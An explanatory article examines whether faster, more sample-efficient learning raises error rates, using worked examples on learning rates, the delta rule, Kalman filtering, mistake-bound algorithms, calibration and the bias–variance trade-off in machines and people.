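# Does faster, more sample-efficient learning raise error rates?

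## What counts as faster learning, and what counts as an error

A learner is anything that changes its answers in response to examples, such as a spam filter, a rat in a maze or a student of French. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples or interactions to reach a given level of performance. Its error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong.

People use "faster" for several different changes to a learner and "error" for several different failures, so whether faster learning raises error rates depends on which ones they mean. It also depends on what is kept equal when comparing a fast learner with a slow one: the number of examples, the computing time, the final accuracy, or the kind of test case.

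### Meanings of "faster"

Faster learning most plainly means learning from fewer examples. In this sense, a child who picks up a word after hearing it twice learns faster than one who needs to hear it twenty times, regardless of how much time each child takes.

A learner can also take larger steps. Most machine-learning programs store what they have learned in adjustable numbers called weights. After each example or small group of examples (a batch), the program shifts the weights in the direction that would have reduced its error. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far they shift. A large step changes the weights a lot based on little evidence, so accidental features of that evidence also have a larger effect.

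The program can also make more updates per example by going over the same data repeatedly. For systems that learn by acting, such as robots and game-playing programs, the update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates for each new interaction with the environment.

Finally, "faster" can mean less time on the clock. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight graphics processors in as little time as possible. Each model must reach a fixed validation loss, which is the average penalty for poor predictions on text outside the training set. Because every successful entry meets the same target, the leaderboard can't show whether faster training raises error by that measure.

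These meanings of faster learning can conflict. A larger batch shortens a training run because many processors can work on it at once and the run needs fewer sequential steps, but past some size the model learns less from each example. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, looked for that critical size in OLMo, a family of open language models. They started short runs of 2 billion tokens (word fragments) from saved points in the original training, using different batch sizes, and noted where the loss began to rise. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. They then trained a model of 1 billion weights, starting with a small batch and doubling it as the critical size grew. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. In this case, shortening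 the run did not increase error, because the batch size was raised only when training could use larger batches efficiently.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, made the opposite trade, using more computation to learn from less text. With a fixed supply of 200 million tokens, repeating the text too often or enlarging the model too much eventually raised the loss, because the models overfitted, learning accidental details of their training text. The loss kept falling once the researchers strengthened weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. It fell further when they averaged several separately trained models. They estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of this recipe. That limit is an extrapolation; the best combination they trained was equivalent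 to having 3.75 times as much text. Such a system learns from fewer examples but needs far more computation, so whether it counts as faster depends on whether text or computation is scarce.

### Meanings of "error"

Early errors are the mistakes a learner makes while it is still learning. Lasting error is the error rate that remains once learning has settled. Which matters depends on the use. A manufacturer that trains a diagnostic device before selling it can ignore the device's early errors, while a delivery robot that learns on a public pavement makes its early errors among pedestrians.

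A confident error is a wrong answer to which the learner assigned a high probability. If people or other software act on confident answers and check only doubtful ones, confident errors do more damage than hesitant ones because they go unchecked.

Errors also differ in the cases where they occur. A model may do well on data like its training data and badly on data unlike it, so its accuracy figure depends on the test set. Even on the same test set, two learners that each get 90% right may fail on entirely different cases. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* argues that comparing AI systems with people on accuracy alone could suggest a similarity of processing or knowledge that does not exist.

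### An apparent paradox

If sample efficiency means reaching a given error rate after fewer examples, then the more efficient learner makes fewer errors on the same amount of data by definition, and the claim that faster learning raises error rates is a contradiction. Suppose learner A first reaches 10% error after 1,000 examples and learner B first reaches it after 5,000. A is more sample-efficient, and after 1,000 examples its error rate is 10% while B's is still above 10%.

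The definition guarantees little beyond that, because it compares the learners at only one level of performance. Their curves may cross afterwards. For example, A might stall at 8% error while B, given 100,000 examples, reaches 4%. The definition also covers only the kind of data used to measure efficiency. Kim and colleagues mainly measure loss on new text from the same source as the training text, and on that measure a more data-efficient learner cannot have a higher loss from the same data.

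So the worry must be about something the definition leaves out. Some of the training labels may be wrong. The learner may get its speed from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that is false. Conditions may change after training. New learning may overwrite old knowledge. Or the learner's confidence may grow faster than its accuracy.

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence on changed conditions. It tested language models on 14 datasets covering three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether a review is favourable, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. The study made models more sample-efficient by making them larger, giving them more text in initial training, or phrasing the task as a natural-language prompt. It then compared how models with equal accuracy on familiar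 data performed on unfamiliar data. Larger models needed fewer examples on every task, but on average they held up better on unfamiliar data only in the review task. They held up worse in one pairing, where models trained on single sentences were tested on whole film reviews. Those inputs were much longer, and size did not help with that.

Liu and colleagues measure robustness relative to accuracy on familiar data. They attribute the decline in robustness to larger models improving on the sentences but not on the long reviews, so the decline need not mean more errors in total. The models tested are also small and old by present standards. Still, the study establishes that sample efficiency on one kind of data is a poor guide to error on another.

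### The halving algorithm and one false label

Wrong labels can be analysed more exactly. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) analysed what is now called the mistake-bound model. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is true. In each trial, it receives a case, answers yes or no, and then finds out the correct answer. The learner's score is the largest number of mistakes it could make on any sequence of cases, even one picked by an adversary.

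The halving algorithm is a simple learner for this setting. It gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give, and after each trial it removes every rule that was wrong. When the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so it removes them. The true rule is never removed, so at least one rule always remains. Starting from 1,024 rules, ten halvings leave only one, so the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, however many cases it sees. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the starting number of rules.

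The bound limits how many mistakes occur, but not when they occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary could repeat one familiar case any number of times before introducing a new one, so a mistake can come late. Striking out the most rules also doesn't always lead to the fewest mistakes. Littlestone constructs a list of nine rules on which halving can make three mistakes, while a more careful learner never makes more than two.

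For some lists, ten mistakes is the best guarantee available. Suppose a machine scores factory parts from 1 to 1,023, and a part is good if its score is below an unknown cut-off between 1 and 1,024. Each possible cut-off is one rule on the list. Littlestone proves that an adversary can force any learner to make ten mistakes on a list like this.

Now suppose the true cut-off is 700, and an inspector wrongly marks a part with a score of 512 as bad. The algorithm rules out every cut-off above 512, including the true one. The next part scores 511 and the inspector correctly marks it good, which rules out every cut-off of 511 or below. After two examples, only 512 is left, and the algorithm is wrong about every score from 512 to 699. That is 188 of the 1,023 possible scores, or about 18%.

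If training ends there, those errors are permanent. If labels keep arriving, the next correctly marked part in that range contradicts the one surviving rule and empties the list. Halving doesn't restore the true rule in either case. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) state more generally that when no rule on the list fits all the labels, halving eventually eliminates every rule and has nothing left to base a prediction on.

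The weighted majority algorithm handles false labels by learning more slowly. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm chooses the answer backed by the larger total weight. After a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each rule that disagreed with the label by a fixed factor β, between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm. With β at one half, a single false label can halve a rule's weight but can't remove the rule.

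With the same two parts and ties going to "good", the false label cuts the true rule's weight to one half, and the second label doesn't change it. A part with score 600 then gets the wrong answer, which has a weight of 300.5 against 212 for the right one. That mistake halves the wrong answer's weight, so the next part with score 600 gets the right answer.

The guarantee shows what this recovery costs. With β at one half, each mistake reduces the total weight to at most three quarters of what it was. The total starts at 1,024 and can never fall below the weight of the true rule, which is 1 if all labels are correct and one half after a single false one. Solving for the number of mistakes gives these limits:

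| Learner, with 1,024 rules | All labels correct | One false label |
|---|---|---|
| Halving (β = 0) | at most 10 mistakes | no guarantee |
| Weighted majority (β = ½) | at most 24 mistakes | at most 26 mistakes |

Littlestone and Warmuth remark that an algorithm which changes its weights gradually "does not home in as fast". When every label is correct, its guarantee allows 14 more mistakes than the faster algorithm's. If even one label in the sequence is wrong, the gradual algorithm has the better guarantee.

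### Calibration

When the surviving rule in the factory example was wrong, no other rule was left to disagree with it, so a count of votes would have shown complete certainty. Measuring that kind of failure requires comparing confidence with accuracy. A learner's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

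The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The figures below are invented. They describe one learner before and after a change that speeds up its training, tested on 100 questions each time.

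| | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 5 points |
| Before | 85% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 5 points |
| After | 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 points |
| After | 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 10 points |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, while mean confidence rises from 75% to 92%. The expected calibration error rises from 5 points to 12, because confidence now exceeds accuracy by 20 points on 20% of the answers and by 10 points on the other 80% (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10). Per 100 answers, the learner makes 20 errors instead of 30, but it now gives 12 of those wrong answers with 95% confidence, a level it never used before. Someone who reviews only the answers with confidence below 90% would have caught every error before the change and would now miss 12.

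Guo and colleagues observed this in a real image classifier. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers, and the higher confidence carries over to new images, where it is less justified. Temperature scaling can partly correct this by rescaling all the network's raw scores by one number. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this changes confidence without changing classification accuracy.

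Language models can show the same pattern when they adapt to examples in a prompt. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-30B, now an old model, on OpenBook QA, a set of science questions. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised accuracy from 39% to 56%, but also raised the expected calibration error from 0.036 to 0.231. On AG News, however, which involves sorting news items by topic, one example raised accuracy from 37% to 83% and cut the calibration error from 0.261 to 0.043.

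A rise in calibration error doesn't prove overconfidence, because the formula ignores whether confidence was above or below accuracy. On SST-2, the single-sentence review task, the same model reached 93% accuracy with one example, and its calibration error was 0.163. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of that error. The rest, more than half, must come from underconfidence.

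## Choosing how far each example moves the learner

The weighted majority algorithm recovered from a false label because one example could move it only part of the way. In a learner that estimates a quantity, the learning rate similarly limits how far each example moves the estimate. A few lines of algebra show how a higher rate affects early and lasting error.

### The delta rule

The simplest learner of this kind stores one number, its estimate, and corrects it after every observation:

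new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate)

The delta rule corrects an estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between the latest observation and the current estimate. The learning rate a sets that fraction. When a = 0 the estimate never changes, and when a = 1 it becomes the latest observation, so earlier observations have no effect.

Suppose a newcomer to a city uses the rule to estimate how long a bus journey takes. The true average is 30 minutes, single journeys vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 minutes (a variance, s², of 36), and the newcomer's first guess is 10 minutes. The observations are right on average, so each one removes a fraction a of the average gap between estimate and truth. After n observations, the average gap is (1 − a)^n of its original size. Closing 95% of it takes five journeys with a = 0.5 and 29 with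 a = 0.1.

The random variation in the journeys has the opposite effect. The rule makes each new estimate a weighted sum, (1 − a) × old estimate + a × observation. These two parts are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If V is the variance of the estimate, then

new V = (1 − a)² × V + a² × s²

Once learning has settled, V stays the same from one step to the next, and solving for it gives

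V = s² × a / (2 − a)

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations needed to close 95% of the gap | 5 | 29 |
| Typical error after 5 bus journeys | 3.5 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
| Typical error after 29 bus journeys | 3.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Lasting variance | s²/3 | s²/19 |
| Typical lasting error | 3.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error, which includes both the remaining gap and the random variation. The fast learner is closer to the truth for the first 17 journeys, and the slow learner is closer after that. So in a stable world, a higher fixed rate means less early error but more lasting error. When rates are small, doubling the rate roughly halves the time to close the gap and doubles the lasting variance, which raises the typical lasting error by about 40%.

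Above 1, raising the rate no longer speeds up learning either. At a = 1.5, the estimate overshoots the truth by half the previous gap each time. At a = 2, the gap stays the same size, and above 2 it grows.

All of this assumes that the observations are right on average. If a faulty clock records every journey as five minutes shorter than it was, the estimate settles around 25 minutes at any learning rate, and a higher rate only gets it there sooner.

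### Misadjustment

Engineers met the same trade-off when they built machines that learned. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) described Adaline, a device that sorted simple patterns. An operator set a pattern on a grid of 16 switches. The machine multiplied each switch's signal, +1 or −1, by an adjustable weight and added the results to a 17th weight that was always on. The operator compared the total with the desired answer and changed all 17 weights by equal amounts, so that each change removed one seventeenth of the error. This method, now known as least mean squares, is the delta rule applied to many weights at once.

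Widrow and Hoff called the extra error from fast learning misadjustment. It is the extra mean squared error that remains after learning has settled, divided by the mean squared error of the best possible fixed weights. In the bus example, even someone who knew the true average would predict the next journey with a mean squared error of s². The delta rule adds s² × a/(2 − a), so its misadjustment is a/(2 − a), which is 33% at a = 0.5 and about 5% at a = 0.1.

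For a machine with many weights, their formula is

misadjustment = number of weights ÷ (2 × time constant)

where the time constant is the number of patterns it takes for the remaining gap to fall to about 37% of its size. Correcting the whole error on every pattern gives Adaline a time constant of about 17 patterns and a misadjustment of 50%. Correcting only half the error doubles the time constant and cuts the misadjustment to 25%. "The faster the adaptation, the more noisy (and poor) are the adjustments," they wrote. The formula also makes speed more expensive in larger machines of this type, because each additional weight contributes its own random variation.

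Widrow and Hoff reported that simulations closely matched their formulas. The experiment they described in detail tested a related effect, the extra errors that come from learning from few examples. They made 100 patterns by distorting four letters on a 3×3 grid, and the best weights for the whole set misclassified 12 of them. They then trained Adaline on ten patterns drawn at random, repeating them until the weights settled, and tested it on all 100. Over four runs it made 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors. For ten weights and ten examples, theory predicted a misadjustment of 100%, or twice the minimum number of errors. The measured average was 91.5%, though single runs ranged from 58% to 133%. Because the operator made the adjustments slowly in this experiment, the extra errors came from the shortage of examples and not from the step size.

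### Shrinking the steps

Nine years earlier, Robbins and Monro (1951) had shown in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* that a learner in a stable world can avoid lasting error by taking smaller and smaller steps. They wanted to find the input level at which the average response reaches a target, when every trial gives a noisy response. For example, an experimenter might want the dose to which half of all subjects respond, but learn from each trial only whether one subject responded. Under their method, the experimenter lowers the dose after a response and raises it after a non-response, by amounts proportional to 1/n, where n is the trial number. Robbins and Monro proved that the dose converges on the right level from any starting point, provided that the responses are bounded and the response curve rises through the target.

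The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or a learner that starts too far away could stop short of the answer. They must also shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, which keeps the accumulated noise within limits. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64. Steps of 1/n² would fail the first condition because they shrink too fast.

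In the delta rule, setting a to 1/n at the nth observation makes the estimate the ordinary average of all observations so far. The first observation replaces the initial guess completely, and the estimate's variance after n observations is s²/n. In the bus example, the typical error is 2.7 minutes after five journeys and 1.1 minutes after 29, lower at both points than with either fixed rate, and it keeps falling towards zero. So if the quantity being estimated doesn't change, the learner can reduce early error without accepting more lasting error.

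A learner can get a similar benefit by keeping a fixed rate and reporting the average of its recent estimates instead of the latest one, which cancels out much of the random variation. At a = 0.5, a single settled estimate has a variance of s²/3, while the average of 100 successive estimates has a variance of about s²/100. The average of 100 has nearly the same variance at a = 0.1, so the choice of rate hardly affects lasting error.

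### When a slow learner makes more errors

Both remedies rely on old observations staying relevant. Suppose the newcomer has averaged 100 journeys when permanent roadworks make every journey 20 minutes longer. After another 100 journeys, the old ones still make up half of the average. It takes 1,900 new journeys to close 95% of the gap, compared with five at a fixed rate of 0.5.

*Adaptive Social Learning* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) simulates this problem in a network of ten programs that exchange beliefs about whether the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy. The standard method gives past beliefs and new evidence equal weight, so confidence in the right answer builds up over time. When the true state switched from sunny to rainy at step 200, one program's belief began to change only at about step 350. It then passed through "cloudy" and reached "rainy" at about step 550. The paper's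 own method, which uses a fixed step size to discount old beliefs, followed the change almost at once.

That method loses some lasting accuracy in return, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy is different for choices between a few options than for estimates. Bordignon and colleagues proved that, for small steps, the probability of choosing the wrong option falls exponentially with the inverse of the step size. Halving the step therefore roughly squares that probability, so an error rate of 10% would fall to about 1%, but old beliefs would take about twice as long to fade. Slower learning can be worthwhile when the learner only has to pick the right option and the world rarely changes.

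Gradual change can also be put in numbers. Let the true value drift by a random amount with variance q between observations. Adding q to the earlier calculation gives the settled variance of the delta rule's error:

V = ((1 − a)² × q + a² × s²) / (a × (2 − a))

| Drift variance per step | Error variance at a = 0.5 | Error variance at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 s² | 0.05 s² |
| s²/90 | 0.34 s² | 0.10 s² |
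| s²/2 | 0.50 s² | 2.18 s² |

The fast learner has more than six times the error variance of the slow one when there is no drift, but under strong drift the slow learner has more than four times the error variance of the fast one. Their error variances are equal when the drift variance is about one fourteenth of the noise variance. Above that level, the higher learning rate gives the lower lasting error.

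### The Kalman gain

The best rate therefore depends on how uncertain the current estimate is and how noisy the next observation will be. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, works out the rate afresh at every step:

gain = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + variance of the observation)

The gain replaces a in the delta rule. If the filter has the right variances and the noise follows a normal distribution, no other rule has a lower expected squared error.

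For a newcomer whose first guess has a variance of 400, the first gain is 400/436, or 0.92. Each observation makes the estimate more certain, so the gain falls to 0.48 at the second journey, 0.32 at the third and 0.10 at the tenth. These gains are close to the 1/n schedule. A better first guess would have a smaller variance and so a lower starting gain, whereas the plain average ignores the first guess however good it was.

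If the truth drifts, uncertainty grows again between observations and the gain settles above zero. Writing r for the drift variance divided by the noise variance, it settles at

gain = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

The result is 0.5 when the drift variance is half the noise variance, and 0.1 when it is one ninetieth of the noise variance. Each of the two learners in the table is the best possible for one of these cases.

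The filter performs worse when its variances are wrong. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* notes that the Kalman gain slows updating when confidence is high. A filter that wrongly assumes a stable world will keep lowering its gain after the world has changed.

Sudden changes call for a different adjustment, because one surprising observation may mean that all the older ones are out of date. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses this formula:

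learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred, and τ is the relative uncertainty about the current average. Suppose a learner is predicting numbers between 0 and 300 that usually fall near an average, with a standard deviation of 10. On each trial, the average has a one in ten chance of jumping anywhere in that range, and τ is 0.1. An observation that matches the prediction gives a learning rate of about 0.11. A miss of 30 could be noise or a jump, and the rate is about 0.5. With a miss of 50, a jump is almost certain and the rate is close to 1. The learner therefore makes small updates most of the time and large ones only when its old data are probably out of date.

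### Faster learning without a higher rate

Neuroscientists call the conflict between quick updating and accurate estimates the adaptability–precision trade-off. *Optimal structure of metaplasticity for adaptive learning* (Khorsand and Soltani, 2017) studies it in simulated synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the basic model, each synapse is either weak or strong. A reward may strengthen a weak synapse, and a missing reward may weaken a strong one, so the share of strong synapses serves as an estimate of how likely a reward is. When the true probability jumped from 0.3 to 0.8, the estimate moved faster but fluctuated more if synapses switched more readily.

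Khorsand and Soltani defined adaptability as how fast the model approaches its final state, and precision as its signal's sensitivity to differences in reward probability, divided by the noise in that signal. In the basic model, the product of the two depends only on the reward probability, so changing the learning rate can't improve one without reducing the other. The delta rule has a similar tradeoff at small learning rates, where the share of the gap closed per step, divided by the lasting variance, stays close to 2/s².

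The product rose when Khorsand and Soltani gave the synapses hidden states. A synapse deep in the weak group must pass through other weak states before it can become strong, so a single unusual outcome can't change its strength. Synapses near the boundary can still switch. This arrangement, a form of metaplasticity, also adjusts the effective learning rate automatically, so an occasional reward has almost no effect when rewards are rare. The metaplastic models were more adaptable and more precise than basic models with matching effective rates, where precision means telling nearby probabilities apart. They were no longer the best when precision was measured by distance from the true probability, which is closer to the everyday meaning of error. These results also come from simulations, so they show what synapses could do but don't establish whether real synapses work this way.

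People can learn faster by drawing more from each outcome. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, asked participants to choose between coloured shapes whose chances of reward changed every 48 trials. The four objects combined two colours and two shapes. After choosing the red square, someone who learns about objects one at a time updates only their estimate of that object's value. Someone who learns about features updates their estimates for both "red" and "square", and so also learns something about the red triangle and the blue square, which makes learning faster at the same learning rate.

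The two experiments had 92 participants, but the analysis left out 28 whose choices were no better than chance. In one experiment, the features predicted the objects' values well, and models that learned by features fitted the choices of 43 people better than models that learned by objects. In the other, the features predicted the values poorly, and the object-based models fitted the choices of 21 people better. The title's claim of speed without lost precision therefore depends on the features being informative. The team's simulations support this, since the object learner eventually overtook the feature learner when rewards stayed fixed.

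### How people adjust their learning rates

People also change the learning rate itself. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, describe an experiment in which participants predicted each number in a series whose average occasionally jumped. These predictions let the researchers calculate the learning rate directly, as the share of the last error that the participant corrected. Rates tended to rise after large errors, as the formula for sudden changes predicts, but how much they rose varied widely. Some participants used rates near zero after small errors and near one after surprising ones, while others hardly changed theirs.

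*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), by Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, concludes that people judge optimally how changeable their surroundings are. Their Bayesian model, which estimated the changeability of the rewards, fitted people's choices better than two conventional learning models did, even though its predictive part had no parameters fitted to individuals and the conventional models had 18 and 36. The difference was small, however, with the Bayesian model predicting 87% of choices correctly and the other two 85% and 86%.

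Nassar and Gold simulated learners that adapted their learning rates, then fitted a model with a fixed rate to the results. The fitted rate was higher than the rates the learners typically used, because the short bursts of fast learning after a change influenced the fit most. The fixed-rate model still passed the usual statistical checks. So when a study reports one high learning rate per person, those people may still learn slowly most of the time.

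*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) reports a larger study in which participants chose repeatedly between two options. The options' average rewards were steady in a reference condition, steady but with more noise in a second, and drifting in a third. In samples of 154 and 142 people, fitted learning rates were higher when rewards drifted. People with higher rates also made smaller random errors when updating their values, with a correlation of −0.36 in the first sample. This correlation can't show that the higher rates caused the smaller errors. In all three conditions, people chose less accurately than a Kalman filter set to the true variances.

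Learning rates in these experiments could reflect either a reaction to recent errors or knowledge of the situation. Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, designed a crab-fishing game to separate the two. Participants made 60 visits in total to six places around an island. On each visit they dropped a cage ten times, and after each drop they saw where the crabs had come up. In two of the places, the crabs' average position varied a lot between visits but the crabs stayed close to it, so one sighting was very informative and the best first learning rate was high. In two others, the average position varied little between visits and the crabs were scattered around it, so the best first rate was low. In the remaining two, the two variances were equal, so the best first rate (the Kalman gain) was one half.

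The researchers chose the variances so that the first sighting was statistically the same everywhere, so any difference in how far people moved the cage after that sighting had to come from what they had learned on earlier visits. Among 50 participants, learning rates after the first sighting were higher in the low-noise places than in the high-noise ones, though the difference between medium and high noise was not statistically reliable. In a second experiment with 53 people, these rates differed between all three noise levels. In both experiments, learning rates also fell by almost 0.06 per trial during a visit, as a Kalman filter's would.

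People still didn't follow the filter closely. Simoens and colleagues fitted three types of model to the first experiment, and the Kalman filter fit worst. The best model started each visit with a rate learned for that place, then raised or lowered it in response to prediction errors. People in these studies adjust their learning rates in the right direction, but the evidence that they do so optimally is weaker.

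### Training deep networks

Each training batch gives a deep network only a noisy estimate of how to change its weights to reduce the loss. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a good setting, much like the bus estimate. Engineers therefore commonly start with a high rate and lower it. The early steps cover most of the distance, and the later, smaller ones let the noise average out. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so unlike a network being fine-tuned, it has no earlier skill for the large steps to damage.

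For this reason, a high early learning rate often doesn't raise the finished network's error, as long as the rate falls later and never gets high enough to make training unstable. The OLMo run with growing batches offers some indirect support, though it tested batch size and not the learning rate. The noisy directions from its small early batches did not raise its final loss.

A falling rate can be best even without noise. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, studied a learner that earns a reward for its performance throughout training and pays a cost proportional to the square of its learning rate. They derived the best rate at each moment:

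learning rate = √((final performance − current performance) ÷ cost of effort)

When the remaining shortfall has dropped to a quarter of its original size, the best rate is half what it was. The rate falls because an early improvement increases reward for the rest of training, while a late one has little time to make up for the penalty it incurs. In handwritten digit recognition, this schedule earned more total reward during learning, after subtracting penalties, than the best fixed rate. But a schedule that maximises reward during learning may not give the lowest error on new cases.

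Hardt, Recht and Singer addressed error on new cases in *Train Faster, Generalize Better* (2016). They imagined training the same network twice, on two datasets that differ in a single example. If the two trained networks stay close together, no single example can have much influence, and performance on the training data should carry over to new data. When the loss has a single smooth valley and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example never drives the two sets of weights further apart. Only a step on the differing example can do so, and with n examples the chance of drawing it is 1 in n. This leads to the bound

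expected gap between test and training loss ≤ (2L² ÷ n) × sum of all learning rates

where L limits how steeply the loss on any example can change with the weights. A run of 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 has the same bound as a run of 100 steps at 0.1, because the rates add up to 10 in both. On this account a higher rate does no harm if it shortens training in proportion.

For losses with many valleys, like those of deep networks, Hardt, Recht and Singer's result requires the learning rate to fall at least as fast as a constant divided by the step number. The result limits only the gap between test and training loss, and a run that stops too early can have a tiny gap and still perform badly on both. If training uses each example only once, the loss on each batch when it arrives already measures performance on new data. Any harm from a badly chosen learning rate then appears in the training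 loss, which the bound does not limit.

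## Choosing how much to assume before seeing data

Whatever its learning rate, a learner can also learn faster by assuming more before it sees data. A newcomer who correctly believes that bus journeys take about half an hour needs few journeys to reach a good estimate, while one who wrongly believes they take two hours starts with a large error to correct. Such an assumption is called a prior, or an inductive bias.

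### Why few examples require assumptions

Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no assumptions can't generalise. Suppose a spam filter looks at five yes-or-no features of each email, which gives 32 possible kinds of email. A rule labels every kind as spam or not spam, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If the filter considers all of them and has seen the correct labels for 20 kinds, 4,096 rules still fit. For any kind it hasn't seen, exactly half of those rules label it spam, so the filter has no basis for choosing a label.

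Now suppose the filter assumes that the presence or absence of a single feature determines whether a message is spam. That leaves ten rules, and the halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes in finding the right one. The filter learns this fast only because of the assumption. If spam really depends on a combination of two features, every one of the ten rules will eventually misclassify a message.

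Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, made a similar argument about statistical learners. A learner that assumes the form of the answer, such as a straight line, needs far fewer examples if the form is right but settles on a wrong answer if it isn't. They described such "dedicated machines" as "harder to build but easier to train." A learner flexible enough to approximate any answer will reach the right one with unlimited data, but it may need a huge number of examples for even a rough approximation.

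Flexible methods can still work on modest samples. Geman and colleagues describe a General Motors project that used one to study 80 variables in the casting of engine parts, with 470 training examples. The project found settings that cut the scrap rate by more than 75%, although the statisticians had first adapted the method to what they knew about the production process.

### The bias–variance decomposition

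Geman and colleagues also point out that, on a small sample, a learner that assumes a slightly wrong form can be more accurate than a flexible one. To see why, imagine training the same learner many times on different random samples of the same size. Let f be its estimate from one sample, m the average of its estimates over all samples, and t the truth. The error of a single estimate splits into two parts:

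f − t = (f − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the samples gives

mean squared error = average of (f − m)² + (m − t)² + 2 × (m − t) × average of (f − m)

The last term is zero, because the estimates are above their own average as much as they are below it. This leaves

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance is how much an estimate changes from one sample to another, and bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. Predictions of new observations also contain error from the noise in those observations, which no method can remove.

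Assumptions usually reduce variance but risk adding bias. One simple learner predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar training examples. With k = 1, it can follow fine detail, but one odd example can spoil a prediction. If k equals the size of the training set, odd examples have little effect, but the learner predicts the same outcome for every input.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for a single average. Suppose a learner has four observations of a quantity, each with variance 1. Their plain average has no bias and a variance of 1/4, so its mean squared error is 0.25. A second learner takes the point halfway between that average and a prior guess. Halving the weight on the data divides the variance by four, and the bias is half the error in the guess.

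| | Variance | Bias² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior guess | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guess off by 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.085 |
| Guess off by 2 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1.06 |

Without a prior guess, the learner would need 12 observations to get its error down to 0.085. A somewhat wrong guess therefore makes it about three times as sample-efficient. The guess helps as long as it is off by less than 0.87. Beyond that, the learner would do better without it.

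### How a wrong prior produces confident errors

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate answer. It multiplies each probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that candidate is correct, and rescales the products to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the data.

A Bayesian learner that ends up halfway between its guess and the data must treat the guess as worth four observations, which means giving it a variance of 1/4. For normal distributions, the inverse of the posterior variance is the inverse variance of the guess plus that of the data's mean, here 4 + 4 = 8. The learner therefore reports a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35.

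That calculation doesn't depend on where the observations fell, so the learner reports a standard deviation of 0.35 whether its guess was off by 0.3 or by 2. When the guess is off by 0.3, the learner's 95% intervals contain the truth about 98% of the time. When it is off by 2, the same assumption that sped up learning pulls the estimate an average of 1 away from the truth, or almost three reported standard deviations, and the intervals contain the truth only about 11% of the time.

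The data can show that the guess was given too small a variance. If the stated variance were right, the average of the four observations would typically fall within about 0.7 of the guess. When the guess is off by 2, the average typically falls about 2 away. A separate check on this distance would often catch the problem, but ordinary updating doesn't include one.

More data also reduce the effect of a wrong guess. After 96 observations the guess has only 4% of the weight, so a guess that was off by 2 adds a bias of just 0.08, less than the reported standard deviation of 0.10. The mean squared error is 0.016, still above the plain average's 0.010.

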